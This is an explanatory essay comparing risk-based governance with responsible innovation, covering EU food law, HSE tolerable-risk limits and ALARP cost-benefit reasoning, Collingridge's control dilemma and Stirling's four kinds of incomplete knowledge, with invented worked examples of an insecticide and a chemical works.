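# Responsible innovation and risk-based governance: two ways of framing emerging technology

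## What are risk-based governance and responsible innovation?

Risk-based governance and responsible innovation are two approaches to deciding whether and how a new technology should go ahead. Under risk-based governance, a regulator estimates how likely a technology is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with an accepted limit. Regulators handle pesticides, food additives and nuclear reactors in roughly this way. Responsible innovation is a newer and looser approach, whose advocates want researchers, companies and funders to think ahead about unintended effects, question their own assumptions, listen to people outside the laboratory and change course when they learn something. Responsible innovation also involves asking what a technology is for, as well as what harm it might do.

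The choice between the two matters most for emerging technologies, which are still taking shape and whose uses and effects nobody can yet describe with confidence. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer (2018), writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, give gene editing, autonomous vehicles and artificial intelligence as examples. They think governments have a legitimate interest because these technologies can disrupt existing social orders, often in uncertain ways.

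The two approaches differ in how they frame an assessment. Framing means choosing which questions, options, harms and benefits to consider before anyone weighs the evidence. For example, an assessor who asks whether a device that connects a patient's brain to a computer is safe and works will gather evidence on infections and failed electrodes. That evidence can't settle whether the manufacturer should have access to a record of the patient's brain activity. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer similarly observe that existing safety and efficacy rules apply to neurotechnology in general but may miss long-term questions about human agency and mental privacy.

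### Hazard, risk and the decision

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the foundation of food law in the European Union, defines the main terms, hazard and risk. A hazard is something in food or animal feed, or a condition of it, that could damage health. Risk depends on how likely the hazard is to damage someone's health and how severe the damage would be. Salmonella in an egg is a hazard even if the egg stays in its box. The risk depends on how likely someone is to eat the egg undercooked and how ill they would become.

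The simplest such function is multiplication. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equal to one certain death, since the expected toll is one death in both cases. Many people would not treat the two as equal, and the legal definition does not require them to, because it does not specify the function. Somebody has to choose one, and they cannot do so from toxicology alone.

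Risk assessment is the scientific part of the work. In the regulation it has four steps:

1. Hazard identification: what could cause harm?
2. Hazard characterisation: what harm does it do, and at what dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of it reaches people?
4. Risk characterisation: what do the earlier findings, taken together, imply about the risk?

In risk management, which follows risk assessment, officials weigh policy alternatives, consult interested parties and choose controls, taking account of the assessment and "other legitimate factors". European law separates the two activities. The European Food Safety Authority, which the same regulation created, gives scientific opinions, and the EU institutions and member states decide how to act on them.

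In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council accept that scientific risk assessment cannot always provide all the information a decision needs. They list societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental considerations among the "other legitimate factors" that may count. The statute therefore allows for reasons other than risk, but it leaves them to the risk managers, who usually take them up after scientists have settled which harms to measure. Advocates of responsible innovation object to that order.

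### One proposal, two sets of questions

Suppose a company wants to sell a new insecticide for apple orchards. (The product and all its figures are invented.) Toxicologists find that high doses damage the livers of rats. The highest dose that causes no damage is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide this by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another, which gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. Surveys of what people eat suggest that a child who eats a lot of apples would take in 0.02 milligrams per kilogram a day, a fifth of the limit. The risk manager approves the product and requires growers to wait two weeks between spraying and picking.

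That calculation includes no probability. Instead, regulators set the limit low enough that they expect no harm below it. This is still risk-based governance, because the decision depends on comparing estimated exposure with an accepted limit.

Someone working in the spirit of responsible innovation would have started earlier, probably before the company had a product. They would have asked what the insecticide was for, since it might save a harvest that growers would otherwise lose, or it might mainly let them keep planting a single variety that pests attack easily. They would also have asked whether predatory insects would work as well, and whether anyone had paid for research into them. The growers and the company stand to gain, but a responsible innovator would want to know whether anyone had asked the beekeepers and the fruit pickers. Another question is whether the company would have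 anything to offer besides a stronger spray if the pests became resistant in six years.

A feeding trial cannot answer these questions. Some need other evidence, such as field trials of predatory insects. Others need a judgement about what sort of farming people want, and it matters who makes that judgement. The insecticide could easily pass the feeding trial and fail on these other questions. Conversely, a product with an admirable purpose and wide public support may still poison children, and only measuring doses will reveal that. Jonny Hankins, who made the case for responsible innovation on a University of Manchester policy blog in 2014, accordingly limited his criticism, calling regulation based on risk inadequate "at least on its own".

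### Where the two approaches came from

Risk assessment grew out of the regulation of nuclear power, transport and chemicals from the 1960s onwards. Reactor engineers needed figures for accidents too rare to study from experience, and chemical regulators needed a way to deal with substances that might cause cancer at low doses. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued water quality criteria for 64 contaminants, the first time it had applied its quantitative procedures to a large number of carcinogens. Meanwhile, critics were challenging federal decisions on substances including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, and Congress ordered a study of how agencies assessed such risks. The National Research Council published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators know as the Red Book. Its four steps, which the National Academies'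 *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* sets out, are almost the same as those European food law adopted in 2002. The only difference in name is the second step, which the Red Book called "dose-response assessment". The Council's committee did not recommend radically reorganising the agencies, because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix.

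Responsible innovation has more scattered roots. One is technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social effects, often on behalf of a parliament. Another is science and technology studies, the academic field concerned with how societies and technologies shape each other. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), also point to the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, which ran from 1969 to 1991, and to the research on ethical, legal and societal implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project from the late 1980s. The name took hold around 2010, largely because research funders adopted it. According to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the British national assessment of university research, the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around "responsible research and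 innovation". In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, began asking for it in the projects it funded. In *Responsible research and innovation* (2012), Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe, who did much to shape the idea, suggested that it appealed to policymakers because they had grown more willing to question risk-based regulation as the predominant way of governing innovation, were uneasy about how to proceed under uncertainty, and were under pressure to show that publicly funded science benefited the public.

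Responsible innovation has never had an agreed definition. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, define it as looking after the future by means of "collective stewardship" of research and innovation today. The European Commission described it as aligning research with the values, needs and expectations of society. These definitions differ somewhat, since a society may expect, and even want, things that a careful steward would refuse. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), conceded that the term lacked clarity "both in concept and practice". Risk assessment was clearer because it had four steps that an official could look up.

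### The dilemma of control

Much of the case for responsible innovation rests on an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is expensive and slow to change. The critic Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge on the first half of this problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

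The orchard example shows both halves of the problem. While the insecticide is still a candidate molecule, the company can drop it and lose only some laboratory time, but nobody has seen what it does to a valley over ten years. A decade later, the beekeepers have evidence of its effects, but growers have planted varieties that depend on the spray and bought machines to apply it, so a ban would ruin some of them. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer describe this as a problem of investment and "path dependencies", meaning that earlier choices raise the cost of later ones. They add that stepping in early can also close off useful options before anyone has explored them, which advocates of early action tend to overlook.

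Controlling a technology also takes more than knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the capacity to intervene into four parts: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A regulator that knows exactly what is wrong with a product may still lack the political support to act.

The dilemma is a serious problem for risk-based governance because risk assessors need data, which arrive late. Hankins argues that people can usually quantify a technology's risks only when it is mature enough for them to picture its uses, and by then problems are harder to correct. His argument is strongest for technologies unlike any existing ones and weaker for products that resemble older ones, such as a new insecticide, because toxicologists have tested many insecticides and know which harms to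 look for.

Genus and Stirling report that some writers on responsible innovation expect reflective researchers and early public involvement to overcome the dilemma. David Guston, an American scholar of science policy who contributed to the OECD chapter, recommends foresight, public engagement and collaboration across disciplines. He says that these offer the best hope of living within the dilemma but do not resolve it. Guston's view seems sounder. Talking to beekeepers before the first spraying would bring out their worries and give the company local knowledge it lacks, but it could not produce ten years of observations.

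Collingridge put much of his effort into the other half of the problem, keeping technologies changeable. He wanted decision-makers to prefer "corrigible" technologies, whose mistakes people can detect and correct, and to keep several options open so that a society never depends on one. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system of many small units, which is far easier to change than a few huge plants tied to specialised infrastructure. They complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. The complaint is fair, because corrigibility is the part of his advice that decision-makers can follow without knowing the future.

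### The precautionary principle

Governments had meanwhile developed their own rule for acting on incomplete knowledge, the precautionary principle. The best known of its many versions is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific doubt as a reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

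The wording is more modest than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delaying action, and only where the threatened damage is serious and the remedy is worth its cost. It does not require proof that a technology is safe, or require governments to ban anything.

European food law contains a different version. Under Article 7 of the 2002 regulation, authorities may adopt provisional measures when an assessment has identified possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty persists. This rule is broader than the Rio one in that the harm need not be serious or irreversible. But the measures must be proportionate, restrict trade no more than necessary, and be reviewed within a reasonable time. The drafters set these conditions because national governments had been invoking precaution on their own terms, and barriers to trade had followed.

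Precaution is different from responsible innovation, though readers sometimes confuse the two. The European regulation places precaution inside risk management, as guidance for officials whose risk assessment is incomplete. It changes how much evidence they need before acting against a harm, but it does not lead them to ask whether the orchard needed an insecticide.

### Two framings, often in one institution

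Risk-based governance and responsible innovation are framings, and one institution can use both. The European regulation that bases food law on risk analysis also requires open public consultation while that law is being prepared, and gives the Food Safety Authority the task of looking out for emerging risks. EPSRC has tried a "stage gate", a checkpoint at which researchers had to resolve the ethical issues in their work before receiving further money. A laboratory that passes such a gate must still satisfy the ordinary safety inspectors.

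Policymakers can use both approaches without giving them equal weight. European law requires consultation on the making of food law in general, so a beekeeper may have had a say in the rules but not in the approval of a particular spray. The important things in practice are when each set of questions comes up and whether an unwelcome answer can still stop or redirect the project.

That choice of questions is now being made for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI developers have based their safety policies largely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt when reached.

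## How does risk-based governance decide what is safe enough?

Regulators set limits on risk for reactors, railways and chemical works long before anyone proposed a capability threshold for an AI model. Somebody has to choose each limit, and even when an activity falls within it, regulators usually ask how much more the operator should spend on making it safer.

### What is a risk, in numbers?

Risk analysts still cite a definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Their paper *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) breaks a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The analyst answers with a list of "triplets", (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is a measure of the damage. Kaplan and Garrick define the risk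 as the whole list.

Suppose a chemical works stands beside a housing estate of 2,000 people, and analysts identify three accidents that could kill residents.

| Accident | Chance in a year | Deaths | Chance × deaths | Chance in a year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic leak | 1 in 50 | 1 | 0.02 | about 1 in 47 |
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | about 1 in 900 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

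Multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding up the results gives the expected harm:

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ = 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 deaths a year

That is one death every 25 years on average. Spread evenly over 2,000 residents, it gives each a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in an accident at the works in any one year.

Many engineers define risk as this expected value, according to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick thought the definition misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than the product of the two. *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, van der Heijden's (2019) review of the academic literature, mistakenly attributes the product definition to them.

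They wanted a curve. To draw it, the analyst ranks the scenarios by severity, adds up their probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. The last column of the table gives the points for the chemical works. When damage is measured in deaths, regulators call the result an FN-curve, because it shows the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. If the works could only leak, but leaked twice as often, the expected harm would still be 0.04 deaths a year, but the curve would stop at one death instead of extending to a hundred.

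Chemicals that harm people slowly need a different procedure, since there may be no accident to list, so assessors follow the four steps of the Red Book. In a hypothetical case, a solvent has seeped into a town's wells. Studies of factory workers show that it causes cancer, and assessors calculate that drinking water with one microgram of it per litre adds 1 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk. The wells contain half a microgram per litre and supply 20,000 people, so the assessors expect one extra case of cancer over a lifetime.

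The weak point is usually the second step, dose-response assessment. Most of the evidence comes from high doses, often in rats, and the assessor has to choose a curve that extends it to the low doses people encounter. A straight line to zero implies some risk at every dose, while a curve with a threshold may imply no risk at those low doses. The Red Book acknowledged that data alone could not settle such choices and recommended that agencies write guidelines in advance, so that an assessor could not pick whichever curve suited the case.

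Accident analysts have a similar difficulty with rare events. The owner of the chemical works may have records of leaks but will have none of explosions. Kaplan and Garrick therefore separate frequency, which people can measure by counting, from probability, which expresses how confident someone is. An analyst who is unsure how often explosions happen should draw a family of curves and report, for example, 90% confidence that the true frequency lies below a given curve.

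They also answer critics who had objected to a well-known American study of reactor safety, arguing that no list of accidents is ever complete. They propose adding a category for "other" accidents and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened so far. The reasoning is sound, but it gives weak reassurance about disasters. A thousand plant-years without an unlisted accident make it unlikely that such accidents occur more often than about once in 330 plant-years, but provide almost no evidence about whether they occur once in 10,000. For a new technology with no operating record, analysts may be unable to draw even the first of these conclusions.

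### Finding a limit in what people do, or in what they say

An estimate of 1 in 50,000 does not show whether the works is safe enough. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, suggested in the journal *Science* that accident statistics already contained the answer. He assumed that societies arrive by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between an activity's risks and benefits. An analyst could then infer people's "revealed preferences" from the risks they already ran.

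Starr calculated the deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities and compared them with the monetary benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people would accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power generation.

Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks has lasted better than his factor of 1,000, which depends heavily on measuring risk per hour of exposure. Someone might ski for 40 hours a year, but someone who lives near a power station is exposed to its risk for all 8,760. If skiing is 1,000 times as dangerous per hour, it is less than five times as dangerous per year.

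In a 1978 reply, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted that behaviour reveals what risks people find acceptable. A worker may take a dangerous job without knowing the danger, or because there is no other job in town. They instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable from each.

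The respondents generally thought existing risks were too high. They also saw little relation between the 30 items' risks and their benefits, which is a problem for Starr's method because it requires society to have already struck a sensible balance between the two. But they did accept more risk in return for more benefit when they could set the acceptable level themselves. Their answers also depended on the kind of risk, particularly how much they dreaded it and how unfamiliar it was.

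Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent a country, and survey respondents don't have to pay for the safety they ask for. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed evidence on both the risks people put up with and the risks they say they want, and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. Their doubt seems justified, because even with perfect data, an official would still have to decide which kind of evidence to go by.

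### Britain's limits

Some regulators have nevertheless published numbers. Among the clearest are those of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work. They go back to 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he also thought that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published the nuclear guidelines in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries.

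HSE divides risks into three regions. If a worker's chance of being killed exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, or that of a member of the public exceeds 1 in 10,000, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual cases. Below 1 in a million a year, for either group, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these levels it is tolerable, provided that the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). "Tolerable" means that society will live with the risk to gain some benefit, even if not everybody is content with it, and expects someone to keep it under control.

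The upper limits are examples of a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a decision-maker will accept. HSE sets the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' because the risk is imposed on the public "in the wider interest of society". Starr drew a similar distinction, but with a factor of 1,000 instead of 10.

A limit on individual risk does not cover the chance of many people dying at once, so HSE has a second test for major industrial sites. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented chemical works passes because its explosion has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. At 1 in 4,000 it would fail, although each resident's annual risk would still be only about 1 in 36,000.

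HSE derived the second test from the risks of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. The test therefore applies a political decision about one place to others. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a football ground.

HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related trades and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE describes its figures as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense. Engineers who work with them, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, have complained that industry does not treat them that way. Most real risks fall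 in the tolerable region, so the outcome usually depends on ALARP.

### How much should a company spend on safety?

The law behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the death of a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, not merely equal to it.

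Employers seldom need to do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, so if good practice requires a guard on a machine, they must fit one, however briefly anyone uses the machine. They do the calculation when good practice is missing or out of date, or when the hazard is unusually complex.

Suppose the owner of the chemical works could install automatic shut-off valves that would halve the risk to the 2,000 residents for 25 years.

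1. The works now causes an expected 0.04 deaths a year, and the valves would prevent half of them, or 0.02 a year.
2. Over 25 years they would prevent 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 of a death.
3. At an assumed £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £1 million.
4. With a disproportion factor of 3, the owner should spend up to £3 million.

The £2 million reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, though it is easily mistaken for the price of a life. In 2001, HSE used a figure of about £1 million and explained that this meant an average person would pay about £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At £2 million, they would pay £20. The valves would lower each resident's annual risk by this amount, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000, and 2,000 people paying £20 a year for 25 years would contribute £1 million.

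The factor of 3 is harder to defend. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For the residents, the most the owner should spend could be from £2 million to £10 million. If the valves cost £5 million, whether the owner has to buy them depends on the factor chosen.

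HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 25 years, eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. Even if that figure is multiplied by 10, the company need spend only about £93,000.

The figure is small for such a large accident because the estimated frequency is low, and frequency is the number analysts know least well. HSE therefore asks companies to show how the result changes when the inputs change, and notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If accidents at the chemical works were three times as frequent as estimated, the £3 million would become £9 million, and the owner could not refuse the £5 million valves. Companies also cannot use such a calculation to avoid a statutory duty or justify an intolerable risk.

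### Why regulate this way?

Without a common measure, governments tend to spend money on the wrong dangers. *Risk within reason*, an article on how society manages threats to life, lists trace carcinogens and terrorism among the dangers that receive too much weight, and driving and diet among those that receive too little effort. Suppose £3 million would buy either the valves, which would prevent half a death, or road barriers, which would prevent six. An official could still choose the valves, since the residents may have a special claim on the owner of the works, but would have to give a reason for doing so.

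*Managing risks to the public*, the UK government's guidance to officials, makes a similar case for consistency. It says that wider use of evidence-based values for preventing deaths would increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others, where the costs exceed the benefits. A common value can therefore also show that a department is doing too little, though critics sometimes suspect that such calculations are used only to weaken regulation.

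Numbers also make a decision easier to check. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a qualitative assessment generally produces adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Residents who read that the risk from the works is small can do little except disagree. If they read that the leak frequency is 1 in 50 a year, they can ask for the maintenance records, and an engineer working for them can redo the calculation with a disproportion factor of 10.

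The approach works best where accidents are fairly common or where engineers understand the parts of a system well enough to calculate how they fail together. British road planners have used a standard value for preventing a death to assess safety measures, and HSE based its own value on theirs. Operators of high-pressure pipelines have a detailed guide to the method, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020). Regulators can also use risk estimates to direct their own work. Van der Heijden reserves the term "risk-based regulation" for this narrower practice, in which an agency with too few inspectors sends them where the risks are highest.

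Kaplan and Garrick answer the objection that a risk analysis always leaves something out by arguing that the alternatives need analysing too. Someone who rejects a reactor because of accidents nobody has thought of must consider what would replace it, and the analysis of the replacement will also be incomplete. This is a good answer to people who compare a new technology with perfect safety, but it is less persuasive when the alternative has been running for a century, because accidents nobody had thought of have had much longer to occur and become known.

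### Where value judgements come in

HSE acknowledges that its method involves values. Its upper limits rest on equity, the principle that every person has a right to a certain level of protection. The ALARP calculation rests mainly on utility, the balance of costs and benefits. The two can conflict, since utility alone could justify a very high risk to a few people if enough others gained. Kaplan and Garrick would not have started with a limit, because they held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. For them, the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best available mix of cost, benefit and risk. HSE's combination of equity and utility seems better suited to a public body, because it prevents an operator from justifying a breach of the limit by large benefits to other people.

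Choosing which harms to count also involves values. HSE's numerical limits cover only deaths. Its cost-benefit figures also cover injuries, and at 2003 values they treat one death as equivalent to about six and a half permanently incapacitating injuries. They leave out fear of the works and the loss of a neighbourhood people were fond of. HSE treats such harms as "societal concerns", which can override the figures. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, England, in 1993, the government introduced a licensing system for companies offering such activities. The historic risk of death was low, but a public consultation had supported new controls.

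An average risk doesn't show whose deaths are at stake. The figure of 1 in 50,000 assumes that all 2,000 residents share the risk equally. If all the risk fell on the 200 who live nearest the fence, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit for the public, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. HSE doubles the value of preventing a death when the cause is cancer, on the view that people will pay more to avoid it. There are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, as HSE has acknowledged, so counting the two equally is also a judgement.

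The calculation for the valves left out the discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits because people usually prefer to have good things sooner. HSE recommends 3.5% a year for money and an effective 1.5% for health and safety, since it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. Discounting the deaths prevented would lower the £3 million to about £2.5 million at 1.5%, or about £2 million at 3.5%. The effect is modest over 25 years, but over a century a rate of 3.5% would reduce the value of a life saved to about a thirtieth.

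The people who run the risk are often not the people who benefit. The owner of the works takes the profit, and its customers may live hundreds of miles away. The sum of probabilities and deaths leaves this out. The timing of a decision can also change who receives protection. HSE generally advises councils to refuse permission for new housing where the annual risk of death exceeds 10 in a million. The risk on the estate is 1 in 50,000, or 20 in a million, so HSE would advise against building it beside the works today. The existing residents, however, remain exposed to that risk. HSE's reason is that refusing a new development costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can be expensive.

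Because a limit involves so many judgements, it matters who sets it, and Britain is now reconsidering who should do so for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, proposed in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce made the proposal because it saw the existing culture as overly conservative, and it wanted regulators to apply ALARP more proportionately. In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

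One democratic argument for the change is that voters can remove ministers but not inspectors. But the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* shows that the ministers who would define tolerable risk also want reactors sooner and at lower cost. They have promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

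## What if probabilities or outcomes are unknown?

The calculations for the invented chemical works needed a list of possible accidents and a probability for each. Assessors of a new technology may lack the probabilities, the list or both. Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, has long argued that regulators wrongly treat every gap in knowledge as a risk they can calculate. He sorts these gaps into types and wants experts to give a different kind of advice about each.

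### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can build the loss into the price. Knight called this kind of measurable unknown a risk. He reserved "uncertainty" for situations with no past record to measure from, as when a manufacturer guesses the demand for an unfamiliar product. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, Knight thought people could still form subjective estimates of what they could not measure. Stirling's critics emphasize these estimates.

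In a 1992 paper, Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, added ignorance and indeterminacy to the list. Ignorance means that people don't know what they don't know, and indeterminacy means that the result depends on how people and institutions will behave. The orchard insecticide is a case of indeterminacy, because its safety depends on growers waiting two weeks before picking. More tests on rats can't show whether growers will wait, because that depends on the weather, the price of apples and the chance of an inspection.

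Stirling, drawing partly on Wynne, arranged similar ideas in a four-cell matrix. One axis is how confident someone is in their knowledge of probabilities, and the other is how confident they are in their knowledge of outcomes. Stirling uses "incertitude" as the term for all four cells.

| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident about probabilities | Risk: use risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis | Ambiguity: use public deliberation and multicriteria mapping |
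| Not confident about probabilities | Uncertainty: use scenarios, ranges and sensitivity tests | Ignorance: use monitoring, reversible commitments and a diversity of options |

The risk cell suits road accidents, airline safety and familiar diseases. In *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010), Stirling accepts that risk assessment can give policymakers important information about all three.

Uncertainty in the strict sense means that people know what could happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling gives nuclear meltdowns as an example. Regulators use models to estimate that the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a given reactor is below 1 in a million a year. With about 400 reactors worldwide, that implies at most one release every 2,500 years. But one reactor melted down at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima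 in 2011. From these meltdowns, Stirling estimates that the actual rate is worse than 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, or about one release every ten years.

His comparison is rough. A single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting them as one accident would halve the rate to about 1 in 8,000. A world average also can't refute a figure that engineers calculated for one modern design. But even the lower rate is 125 times the modelled rate, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

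Ambiguity is the least intuitive cell, since it seems odd to have probabilities for outcomes that nobody can define. Stirling explains that people can disagree about an outcome even after it has happened. In British farm-scale trials, first reported in 2003, researchers compared genetically modified (GM) herbicide-tolerant crops with conventional crops. The GM rape and beet were worse for wildlife, and the GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the researchers should have used a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop as the comparison. Stirling and Mayer point out in *Response to Derek Burke and others* that this is a legitimate argument about which question to ask, and that it would remain even if everyone accepted the wildlife counts.

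In the ignorance cell, the harm is missing from the list of possible outcomes. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of refrigerants, seemed particularly benign until chemists worked out that they destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Nobody had calculated the probability of ozone loss because nobody had thought of it. The possibility of "mad cow disease" passing to people was similarly unexpected.

Since some ignorance is always present, an official can't use the cell alone to decide which technologies to worry about. As a partial remedy, Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, suggests looking for properties that would make any surprise worse, such as a chemical's tendency to spread easily, build up in living things or persist for a long time. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and a chemist could have noticed this before anyone understood the ozone reaction.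 The other responses, reversible commitments and a diversity of options, are close to Collingridge's advice to keep technologies corrigible.

Stirling describes the matrix as a heuristic, because the four conditions usually occur together. He also stresses that the cells describe someone's state of knowledge, so two people may reasonably place the same technology in different cells. Other writers use different categories, and the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation based in Switzerland, defines "uncertain" and "ambiguous" somewhat differently from Stirling.

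### One crop in all four cells

Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape shows how the conditions overlap. Some questions about it belong under risk, because researchers can plant a field, count the seeds its pollen fertilises at various distances, and estimate how often a neighbour's crop will pick up the new gene. Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that even here somebody has to judge how to weigh harms against benefits and what conditions of use to assume.

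The gene might also spread to wild relatives and produce weeds that the herbicide no longer kills. That outcome is easy to describe, but its probability across a whole country is uncertain because small trials can't reproduce the complexity of farms and ecosystems. Stirling and Mayer report that molecular biologists tend to be more confident than ecologists that they can predict hazards from the parent plant and the inserted gene. An assessor could work through an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one, then change the assumptions one at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds.

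Even if both groups agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about what counts as harm, and better data on pollen would not settle that. If a company owned the rights to the seed and charged farmers for it each year, some people would call that a harm and others a fair return on research. Stirling lists threats to rural livelihoods, traditional food cultures and crop diversity among the things people mean when they say that GM crops do harm.

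Ignorance here means that the crop may have effects nobody has imagined. Stirling also counts the neglect of alternatives as ignorance. Companies prefer crops they can own, so they invest less in methods such as apomixis, which would let farmers select and reproduce their own varieties. Path dependency then makes the neglected methods harder to revive. Calling this ignorance stretches the word, because plant breeders know that apomixis exists and is short of money, even if they can't know how good it would have become with more funding.

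### Sixty-three studies of energy

Stirling's best-known evidence comes from research on the "external costs" of electricity, a field where risk assessment ought to do well. These costs are the damage to health and the environment that the price of electricity leaves out, and economists have estimated them for decades. A typical study estimates how much pollution a power station emits, how many people fall ill as a result and what their illness costs, then divides the total by the electricity produced. Governments can compare the external cost per unit for coal, gas, nuclear and wind and favour the source with the lowest.

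Stirling collected 63 such studies. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none at all, but results for a single technology differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies. The ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that published cost estimates run from 1 to 50 cents a unit for coal and from 0.1 to 5 cents for wind. A minister who favours wind can cite 50 cents for coal and 0.1 for wind, while one who favours coal can cite 1 cent for coal and 5 for wind. Both will be quoting peer-reviewed research.

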